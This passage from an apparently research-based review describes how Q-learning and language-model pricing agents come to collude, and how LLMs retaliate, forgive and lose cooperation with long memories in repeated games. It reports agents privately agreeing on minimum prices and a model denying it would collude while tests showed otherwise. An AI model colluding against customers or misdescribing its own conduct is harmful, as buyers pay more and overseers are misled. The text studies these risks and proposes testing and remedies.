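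Like the naive learners in the previous section, a Q-learner does not account for how its partner learns. Yet these pairs avoided mutual defection and gained, on average, 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over competing sellers. That share ranged from 70% to 90% as the learning settings varied. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out why neither algorithm cut its price, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair's prices had settled, then forced one algorithm to make the most profitable cut for one period before letting both choose their own prices again. The next table shows a pair that had settled at a price of 1.78, one of the more common outcomes. The size of the forced cut comes from the demand formula.

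| Period | Algorithm forced to cut | Other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1 | About 1.6 | 1.78 |
| 2 | Slightly above 1.54 | About 1.54 |
| 3 onward | Rises gradually | Rises gradually |
| After 5 to 7 periods, in most cases | 1.78 | 1.78 |

The first algorithm's price cut raises its profit from about 32 to 35 for one period. In the next period it earns only about 25, so it has already lost more than it gained. Across all sessions, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

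The algorithm that was forced to cut its price also kept it low in period 2, although its rival had charged 1.78 the period before. This resembles a contrite player accepting retaliation. It more closely resembles a pair using win-stay, lose-shift, in which both players defect once before returning to cooperation. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) used a market simple enough to make the strategies readable and found that the most successful algorithms learned win-stay, lose-shift. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger, under which the algorithms' random experiments would soon have trapped both sellers at low prices.

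### Do the prices stay high because of the punishment?

High prices alone don't show that retaliation sustains them. The algorithms might have stopped experimenting before they discovered that a price cut would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) attributes this objection to Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin. According to the paper, researchers now call collusion genuine if the threat of punishment keeps prices high, and spurious if the algorithms have failed to find a profitable cut.

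Pricing algorithms can reach collusive prices without punishing price cuts. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that estimate demand from past data and maximize only their current profit, so neither has any reason to punish the other. Prices still rise to collusive levels from time to time before falling back. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that short-sighted algorithms reached competitive prices once they could also learn from prices they had not charged. This suggests that their high prices came from missing information rather than strategy.

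In their original experiment, Calvano and colleagues had tried to rule out poor learning as the whole explanation. Deterrence requires both memory and concern for later profits, so if poor learning alone explained the high prices, algorithms that lacked either one should still have charged them. But algorithms without memory earned only modest extra profit, and when algorithms gave later profits little weight (δ = 0.35), the extra profit fell to 16%, not far above what the coarse list of prices could produce by itself. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues also argue, in reply to Asker and his co-authors, that the outcome depends on how algorithms explore, and that those which explore at random learn genuine collusion.

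The forced-cut test is limited, however, because it shows only how a pair responds to a cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also follow a price increase, even though there is little reason to deter one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, then turned learning off in 1,024 trained pairs and ran a wider set of tests to see what the algorithms had already learned.

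| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force a one-period price cut | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Force a one-period price increase | The rival cut its price in 94% of pairs |
| Play against a grim trigger seller that starts with a high price | 77% of algorithms undercut it within four periods and never returned to cooperation |
| Play against an algorithm from another pair | Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels |
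| Calculate the most profitable plan against the usual partner | It earned 17.5% more than the algorithm's own strategy, on average |

Some of these results are compatible with genuine punishment. A rule may punish any departure from the usual prices, including an increase, and it may work only within one pair of algorithms. When Calvano and colleagues gave their algorithms new partners and let them keep learning, extra profits fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

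The last result is harder to reconcile with deterrence. If a threat keeps prices high, an algorithm should not earn more by defecting, but in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one algorithm could have earned more by following a different plan. Calvano and colleagues had found that about half of their sessions were in equilibrium, with tiny losses in the rest. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single price changes, starting from the prices a pair normally charged, whereas theirs allowed a series of changes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained most of their pairs somewhat differently, but in five pairs trained by Calvano and colleagues' rules, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

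After a forced price cut, a return to high prices is weak evidence that the low prices in between were a punishment. In 89% of pairs of algorithms, all 225 combinations of prices eventually led back to the same outcome, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time.

On this evidence, the learned response deters a single price cut but not a well-planned series of them. That may be enough to keep prices high while the algorithms learn, since most experiments late in training are single cuts, but it would not protect them against a competitor that could plan such a series. More advanced learners may do better. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied algorithms that can set any price instead of choosing from a list, and reports that the successful ones discouraged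 price cuts with punishments.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because researchers usually can't inspect the software or force a price cut. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study of German gas stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose 28% when both adopted pricing software, but prices did not change where a station had no local competitor. The software therefore seems to have weakened competition, but the figures do not show whether it did so by retaliating against price cuts.

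### Language models and the fear of a price war

A language model can set prices immediately, whereas a Q-learner needs a very long time to learn one market, and the model's training text already includes a great deal about price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in the same two-seller market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with its own earlier plans. It was instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

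Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. One told the agent not to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that lower prices usually increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with the first version, using GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92.

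Because the agents wrote down their plans, Fish and colleagues could test whether planning to avoid retaliation affected prices. They went back to an early period of a finished game, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose again. It charged 0.039 more on average. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by 0.038. They also deleted the agent's other notes each time, but the deletion cannot explain both effects because the two sentences moved prices in opposite directions.

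The agents retaliated only mildly. When a competitor cut its price by 0.10, agents given the first version of the instructions cut theirs by about 0.01 in the next period, and agents given the second version cut theirs by about 0.002. A seller that copied its rival's price, as in tit-for-tat, would have cut by the full 0.10. Fear of a price war may therefore have restrained the agents more than anything their competitors did. The agents also seemed insensitive to how much the future mattered. When Fish and colleagues added to the second version that early profit was better than late profit, the average price hardly changed.

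The results depend on the model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in a market, each run by a small, inexpensive model. When all four were Claude, they gained 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained none, but only because they priced above the monopoly level and lost customers. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price while its rivals stayed a few cents below. Once prices had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. High prices could therefore last in those markets without reliable retaliation, but Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek because it let rivals undercut it.

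### When sellers can talk, and when they can only watch

Anthropic ran a similar pricing game with three to eight agents, described in its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

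Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Matching can work as a threat, because a seller that expects others to match its cut right away can't expect to win their customers. But competing sellers also match each other's prices, so matching alone is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum price.

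Sellers can also cooperate by holding back output, since scarcity raises the price. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two Gemini agents play a Cournot game, in which they chose quantities x₁ and x₂. Each agent earned its own quantity times 15 − x₁ − x₂. Two selfish players would produce 5 each and earn 25 each. If both held back to 3.75, they would earn 28.1 each. The agents started at 5. In round 2, one agent cut its output to 4 on its own. The other followed later, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75.

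The experimenters then took over one agent's moves for two rounds. The next table pairs each of those moves with the other agent's reply, as Yao and colleagues do, and adds the profits from the formula.

| Round | Opponent's output | Agent's output | Opponent's profit | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 6 | 5.625 (imposed) | 5.0 | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| 7 | 2.5 (imposed) | 3.75 | 21.9 | 32.8 |

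In round 6 the opponent produced the amount that would have been most profitable if the agent had kept its output at 3.75. The agent instead raised its output to 5.0, slightly above its own most profitable amount of 4.69. The extra output lowered the agent's profit by only 0.1 but the opponent's by 1.8, so the move punished the opponent as well as protecting the agent. In round 7 the opponent produced much less than its share, which made up for most of the agent's loss, and the agent returned to 3.75. The opponent earned 46.5 over the two rounds, compared with the 56.3 it would have earned by continuing to cooperate.

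This matches the sequence recommended in earlier sections for restoring cooperation: limited retaliation, some compensation, then a prompt return to cooperation. But it is a single example, and the agent may not have arrived at this behavior on its own. In the study's other game, the prompt recommended cooperation and told agents to punish a partner who exploited them. Cooperation also weakened near the end, when one agent raised its output in round 9 and then played purely for its own profit in the final round.

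### Reciprocity at someone else's expense

Yao and colleagues call 3.75 each the social optimum because it gives the two agents the highest combined payoff. If the agents are sellers, that calculation leaves out their customers. Holding back raises the sellers' joint profit by about 6 but lowers consumer surplus, the usual measure of what buyers gain from a purchase, by about 22.

The same problem affects any method that evaluates an agent by how well it cooperates with other agents. Two colleagues who cover each other's shifts can have the same payoffs as two sellers who keep prices high. An agent that has learned from those payoffs to forgive mistakes, punish in moderation and return to cooperation will be both a good colleague and a reliable member of a cartel. Opponent shaping, which can teach a partner to cooperate, could make the problem worse by teaching a competitor to keep its price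 high. Designers therefore have to include the interests of outsiders in the agent's objective, or make the agent recognize when it should compete.

Telling the agent not to collude is probably not enough. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies on sellers run by DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level. Adding another active seller worked best. Lee describes an experiment with a similar result, in which external enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not.

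Asking the model whether it will collude doesn't help. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered no. A merchant who believed this answer could overcharge customers without meaning to. Testing how the agent behaves is more informative. Calvano and colleagues point out that courts and competition authorities could run a company's algorithm in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a human manager. A forced price cut can be misleading by itself, so they would also need to test how the algorithm responds to price increases and unfamiliar competitors, and calculate whether a smarter rival could profit by defecting.

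## Language models: what they do after being exploited

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025; first version 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. One of GPT-4's opponents was a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine.

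GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in every later round. With a partner that never defected, it cooperated in all ten rounds, so its play resembled grim trigger. Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and tried two cover stories. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version.

GPT-4 did forgive when the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. It returned to cooperation in round 3, as a tit-for-tat player would have done. People were also more forgiving in the noisy games described earlier. However, forgiving lowered GPT-4's own score. When it never cooperated again, it earned 90 points and its partner 10, whereas retaliating once and then cooperating gives each player 74.

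GPT-4's behavior was therefore harsh but not necessarily a mistake. The game had a known length of ten rounds, so constant defection was the equilibrium, and this partner never retaliated. GPT-4 also seems to have recognized what kind of partner it had. When the prompt said in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds.

### Asking for every response

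A single game shows how a player responds to only one history. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this limit by asking about each situation separately. Their prompt described a game of "several rounds" with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and called the two moves L and R. They then told the model either that this was the first round or what both players had chosen in the previous round. The model had to answer with a single letter.

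There are five such situations, and Pal and colleagues asked about each one 50 times. The shares of cooperative answers are the five probabilities that define a memory-one strategy. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Four also always opened with cooperation, and Gemini did so 82% of the time. The table gives the other three probabilities.

| Model | Cooperated after being exploited | Cooperated after exploiting | Cooperated after mutual defection | Closest named rule | Rounds for two copies to recover from one mistake |
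|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver | Needs another error |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay, lose-shift | About 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger | Practically never |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | 100% | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver | About 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat | About 4 |

The last column follows from the other percentages if each is the chance of cooperating in that situation. After a mistake, two copies of Claude alternate defections, as Forgivers do when both players move at once. Two copies of GPT-5 recover faster because GPT-5 is less consistent. About half the time, the copy that exploited its partner defects again, so both copies defect, and then both return to cooperation.

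These estimates are rough. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, so a split such as 13 out of 50 may only mean that the two answers were almost tied, not that the model forgives at random about a quarter of the time.

In games without errors, four of the models never cooperated just after being exploited, while Backhaus and Breitmoser's experienced subjects did so 33% of the time. But after mutual defection, people cooperated only 4% of the time, and every model except GPT-4o was far more willing to cooperate. These models retaliate more reliably than people but then try to restore cooperation, whereas people are more likely to remain in mutual defection.

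In an endless game, all five strategies are partner strategies, so nobody can gain by exploiting them. When the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only those of GPT-4o and Llama are still equilibria. Against Claude, as against the win-stay, lose-shift strategy, a player who always defects does as well as one who always cooperates, and slightly better if the game might end. The same is true against GPT-5, but the gain is only about 0.3%, so not being an equilibrium matters little in a long game with these payoffs.

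Pal and colleagues also had the five models' strategies play each other under 15 sets of conditions, and Claude's earned the most in 12. This is a good result for Forgiver, but nearly all of its opponents were willing to cooperate, and it would do worse among constant defectors.

### Do the models respond to incentives?

People cooperate much less when another round is unlikely. To test whether the models do the same, Pal and colleagues added a line giving the probability (1%, 10%, 20% or 50%) that the game would end after each round. At 50%, δ is 0.5, and even the threat of permanent defection only just deters a selfish player.

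Claude played Forgiver at all four ending probabilities. Llama played grim trigger at all four, so merely mentioning an ending removed its generosity, even when the chance was only 1%. As the chance of an ending rose from 1% to 50%, GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting a partner fell from 86% to 18%, and its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 100% to 64%. Gemini opened with cooperation less often, while GPT-4o showed no clear trend. At 50%, every model except Gemini still opened with cooperation at least 98% of the time.

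The next test changed the payoffs. Cooperating gave the partner 10 points and lowered the player's own payoff by x, which ranged from 0 to 10. Claude used the same strategy for every x from 0 to 9. A constant defector playing against Claude averages 5 + x points, compared with 10 from steady cooperation, so constant defection scores more when x is above 5. At x = 9, the defector averages 14 points and Claude averages 4.5.

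Gemini was more careful, opening with cooperation 92% of the time at x = 1 and 10% at x = 9. GPT-5 also cooperated less as x rose. Llama cooperated erratically after being exploited, doing so 86% of the time at x = 1, 26% at x = 2, 60% at x = 3 and 10% at x = 5. At x = 10, where the payoff from mutual cooperation is no higher than from mutual defection, it did so 94% of the time.

Pal and colleagues also tested whether the models cooperate when no later round follows. In a game with only one round, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini did so 16% of the time, and Llama always did. The researchers then had every pair of models, including copies of the same model, play one game of exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played. The other four models cooperated throughout.

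Claude and GPT-4o therefore defected in a one-round game but cooperated in a tenth round with the same incentives. They may have taken nine rounds of cooperation as a reason to cooperate once more, or they may simply have continued the pattern. Because nobody defected before the last round, these games don't show how the models respond to a betrayal during continuous play.

### What one added sentence can do

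The instructions affected the models' strategies more than the incentives did. Pal and colleagues added one of nine sentences to the original prompt and measured each model's strategy again. The table shows the closest named rule for four of those sentences.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
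| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

Constant defection is a sensible response to the first sentence, since a constant defector never scores less than its partner, but a poor response to the second, because cooperation earns more with a partner that reciprocates. The second sentence hardly changes the task, because the original prompt already said that the reward was the total number of points. The models may have treated it as a hint that the user wanted them to be selfish.

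Kind instructions also made some models easy to exploit. Under "Be a saint", four of the models cooperated every time after being exploited, so a constant defector would get 5 points per round and they would get 0. Claude and GPT-4o did the same when told to accumulate points without exploiting the other agent, though that instruction didn't ask them to stop defending themselves.

Telling the models to "think about fair outcomes" worked better. All five opened with cooperation and returned to it after mutual defection. After being exploited, four of them still retaliated at least 94% of the time, while Gemini cooperated 96% of the time. Wording with no obvious meaning for the game also changed the models' strategies. "Play like a pro" moved Llama from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger, and Claude from Forgiver to roughly win-stay, lose-shift.

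### Twenty-five models against fixed opponents

The responses in Pal and colleagues' main experiment came from separate questions. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, observed 25 models in continuous play across 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts used neutral letters for the moves, showed the full history, and gave the total number of rounds.

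The models played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection. Sixteen of the models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, also played each other. The nine most capable models played each fixed strategy only once per game, so their figures are less precise. The table shows how often six of the models cooperated across the ten cooperation games.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round of ten |
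|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 89% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 72% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 63% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

The models differed widely in how they treated a cooperative partner, but most were harsh toward one that had just defected. Twenty of the 25 cooperated less than 10% of the time after their partner defected. But these figures combine all opponents, including those that always defect, against whom refusing to cooperate is the right response. They also combine rounds in which the partner had exploited the model with rounds in which both had defected. People would also look harsh if their many rounds of mutual defection were counted this way.

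For the same reason, the figures can't establish which named rule a model follows. Affonso describes Claude Opus 4.6 as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as close to grim trigger. But these rules differ only when a partner returns to cooperation during retaliation, and Affonso's averages don't isolate that situation.

The models differ more clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. A selfish player behaves this way in the reputation model of Kreps and his co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in round 9 and 57% in round 10, so it apparently treated the last round like any other. The main reason it didn't cooperate more often is that some of its opponents had been defecting.

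Affonso suggests that the most cooperative Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backward from the end of the game. Pal and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the first explanation. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, never cooperated in their one-round game, where a player that valued cooperation for its own sake should have cooperated.

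Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in both studies, and it behaved quite differently in them. In Pal and colleagues' original test, it came close to generous tit-for-tat. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected, which rewards defection. The prompts, opponents, games and sampling settings all differed, so it is impossible to tell which caused the change. A model's strategy in one laboratory game evidently may not carry over even to another.

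### Mistaking a reciprocator for a defector

Neither study shows why a model keeps defecting. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) looks for the reason in the text that a reasoning model writes before it chooses. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemma games with the usual payoffs, 50 against each of five opponents: constant cooperation, constant defection, random play, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt showed up to ten recent rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round, although every game lasted 30 rounds.

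The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions: what kind of opponent it was facing, and whether it would cooperate or defect. They used the probabilities it assigned to the answers to track its belief about the opponent and its intended move as it reasoned.

For all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse. The belief settled about 29% of the way through the reasoning when the opponent always defected, and 88% of the way through when it played tit-for-tat. The intended move typically settled only at the end. This order suggests that the belief guides the move, but something else could influence both.

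When the partner played tit-for-tat, the model's belief about it was often wrong. The average probability the model gave to the correct answer fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. A tit-for-tat player and a constant defector look identical during a long run of mutual defection, and the model's history, which covers only the last ten rounds, may no longer contain any evidence that the partner ever cooperated. The model defects because it predicts that the partner always will, and the partner then defects in return.

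One cooperative move would show whether the partner plays tit-for-tat or always defects, because only a tit-for-tat player would answer it with cooperation. With a 70% chance of another round, a player who keeps defecting can expect 3.3 points. Returning to cooperation is worth 7 points if the partner uses tit-for-tat, and trying it once loses only 1 point if the partner always defects. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is at least 21%. The model's average estimate of this chance was well above 21%, but that average combines games in which it recognized tit-for-tat with games in which it did not.

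Reasoning worsened the model's choice against tit-for-tat, although it improved the choice against each of the other four opponents. Against tit-for-tat, the model gave the better move a probability of 71% before writing any reasoning and only 35% afterwards. In 95% of the rounds in which it ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had considered the right one more likely at some earlier point.

Once the model correctly recognized that an opponent always cooperated, it defected almost every time, which earns the most against such an opponent. An agent told to "be a saint" would be in that opponent's position. So when a model understands its opponent better, the opponent benefits if it reciprocates but is worse off if it cooperates unconditionally.

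These results come from one fairly small model, whose prompt called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". Akata and colleagues found some evidence that paying attention to the partner can also help a larger model. When GPT-4 played with 195 human participants, asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own slightly increased mutual cooperation.

### From these games to working agents

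The prisoner's dilemma is among the most widely discussed games in the social sciences, so a model's training text probably includes many accounts of tit-for-tat and other strategies. Labeling the moves L and R avoids naming the game, but 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. A model that recognizes them may be repeating advice about good play from its training text. It might act differently in a situation that doesn't resemble a game, such as when a colleague fails to finish a shared task.

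Unfamiliar payoffs partly test whether a model is reciting a learned answer. When Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs, most of the models adjusted their strategies, so those models were not simply reciting a fixed answer. Claude used one strategy for almost every value of x, which could reflect either a stable disposition or a learned standard answer. Akata and colleagues also tested models with cover stories, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving. But a cover story that still lists the payoffs leaves the structure of the game visible.

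Neutral prompts are useful for comparing models, but a working agent has instructions from its owner, which often include a goal such as increasing profit. Since one sentence could change a model's strategy from Forgiver to constant defection, its behavior under a neutral prompt may poorly predict how it will act at work. In the pricing experiments, a small change in the instructions also led agents to charge noticeably different prices.

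The games also remove the hardest part of responding to exploitation, which is noticing it. The prompt lists the other player's choice and the points each player received. A working agent may have to work out from a late file or a missing resource whether another agent has taken advantage of it, and whether it did so deliberately. Pal and colleagues even supplied the agent's own past in their questions. They told GPT-4o that it had exploited a cooperator, although by its own strategy it would never have defected first.

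Results also go out of date quickly, and newer versions have already replaced the models tested here. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 defected in every round if the prompt gave any chance of the game ending, whereas GPT-4o kept cooperating in Pal and colleagues' version of the test. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. Even neighboring versions can differ greatly, as Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did. A company that updates its agent's model could therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats its partners.

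Pal and colleagues' five questions are quick enough that testers could repeat them after every update, using the instructions the agent will actually have. This would reveal a sudden switch to constant defection or unconditional cooperation. To find out whether the agent recognizes exploitation and recovers from it, testers would also have to make the other party refuse to cooperate during a realistic task, then have that party cooperate again and see whether the agent does the same.

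## How much of the past an agent should remember

Pal and colleagues measured how each model responds to a single past round. A working agent may have a record of hundreds of rounds, and its designers have to decide how much of that record to show it. A longer record helps the agent recognize a reliable partner, but it also includes old defections, which can provoke more retaliation.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured which effect is larger. They had copies of the same language model play each other for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, they told each agent that there was a 99% chance of another round and that it should maximize its long-run total, and they showed it the moves and payoffs of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Agents wrote out their reasoning before choosing a move. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on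 four games, with three runs for each combination of model, game and history length.

One game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. Another was a trust game with a similar structure but a larger temptation to defect. The public goods game had three players, who could each put one point into a pot that grew by half. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. If their claims differed, both received the lower claim, with 2 points added for the player who made it and 2 subtracted for the other. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.

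The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, by the number of past rounds they could see.

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 83% | 93% | 99% | 58% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
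| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0% | 100% | 51% | 47% | 33% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 22% | 38% | 40% | 39% | 35% |

Some memory helps. Without any, most models usually defected, but in the prisoner's dilemma, seeing one past round was enough for all seven to cooperate at least 99% of the time. Beyond two rounds, a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. In 15 of those 18, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points as the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% to 20.6%, with most of the drop between three visible rounds (84.9%) and five (36.2%).

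The other ten pairs kept cooperating, but in seven of them cooperation never fell below 99.8% once two or more rounds were visible. The agents in those seven pairs had almost no defections to remember, so their results don't show how they would handle a record of conflict.

Cooperation rates can also exaggerate the damage. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 89% cooperation to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, about what two agents would each get by claiming 4. In the trust game, a player got 10 points from mutual cooperation, 20 from exploiting the partner and 2 from being exploited, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 11, more than they would get from steady cooperation. Still, many of the losses were real. Gemma-3-12B's average payoff in the trust game fell from 8.59 to 5.19, not far above the 4 points for mutual defection.

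### How one defection could spread

Liu and colleagues explain the decline as a chain of events:

1. One agent defects. The experiment imposed no errors, but the models chose their moves with some randomness, so even a cooperative agent could occasionally defect.
2. The partner retaliates.
3. Both defections stay in the prompt. They disappear after two rounds if the agents see two rounds, but stay for 80 if they see 80.
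4. The agents base later choices on this record and defect again, which adds more defections to it.

The agents' written reasoning fits this account. When Gemma could see two past rounds of the trust game, it proposed cooperating to break a run of defections. When it could see 80, it concluded in round 256 that its partner always defected and that it should too. The partner was a copy of Gemma with the same record, and could have reached the same conclusion about Gemma.

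If the explanation is right, early accidents should matter more when the record is long. In the public goods game, the standard deviation across Llama-4-Scout's three runs was 0.2 percentage points with two rounds visible and 24 points with 80 visible.

Liu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' reasoning. As the record grew, words about cooperation became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, while words such as "risk" and "betray" did not become much more common. Agents that kept cooperating also used more language about the future, relative to language about risk and past behavior. This comparison is less informative because the list of backward-looking terms includes "pattern" and "consistently", which an agent might use to describe a long record of cooperation, as Llama-4-Scout did.

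### Four tests of the explanation

A longer record also makes the prompt longer, which might itself impair a model's choices. To separate this effect from that of the record's content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model | Last 2 rounds only | Last 80 rounds | 78 invented rounds and the last 2 |
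|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

Since the number of rounds stayed the same, length alone can't explain the decline. The invented record also raised cooperation above its level when only two rounds were visible, so a long record can raise cooperation as well as lower it. But designers couldn't safely use this remedy, because an agent with a false record of cooperation would keep trusting a partner that had been exploiting it.

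The next test gave the players unequal memories. In the trust game, the agent that saw two rounds cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points more often than the partner that saw 80. Both had played the same game, so the difference probably came from how much of it each could see. The effect on the rest of a group was less consistent. In the public goods game, replacing one short-memory player with a long-memory one lowered GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 47% to 28%, but raised Llama-4-Scout's from 83% to 89%.

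Liu and colleagues treat the short-memory agents as usefully forgiving, but the result in one GPT-OSS-20B group looks more like exploitation than successful forgiveness. The group's only short-memory player contributed 38% of the time, while its two partners contributed 5%. Everyone received the same share of the pot, so the short-memory player earned about 0.33 points less per round than each partner.

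In the third test, the agents chose without writing out any reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher than with written reasoning in 17 of the 28 pairs, lower in 4 and the same in 7. The largest change was in Llama-3.3-70B's trust game, where cooperation rose from 7% to 100%. Written reasoning therefore often makes the problem worse, but the problem can occur without it. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97% to 25% as the record grew. (The GPT-OSS models normally reason before answering, and may have done so here without showing it.) Some agents also seemed to ignore the record when they didn't reason, which would keep them from retaliating for past defections but also from reciprocating cooperation. At nearly every history length, Gemma always claimed 5 in the traveler's dilemma and never contributed in the public goods game.

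Finally, Liu and colleagues tested whether thinking about the future protects cooperation. They trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen because they discussed long-term consequences, regardless of the move that followed. When the model could see 80 past rounds, cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also rose in the games not used in training, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

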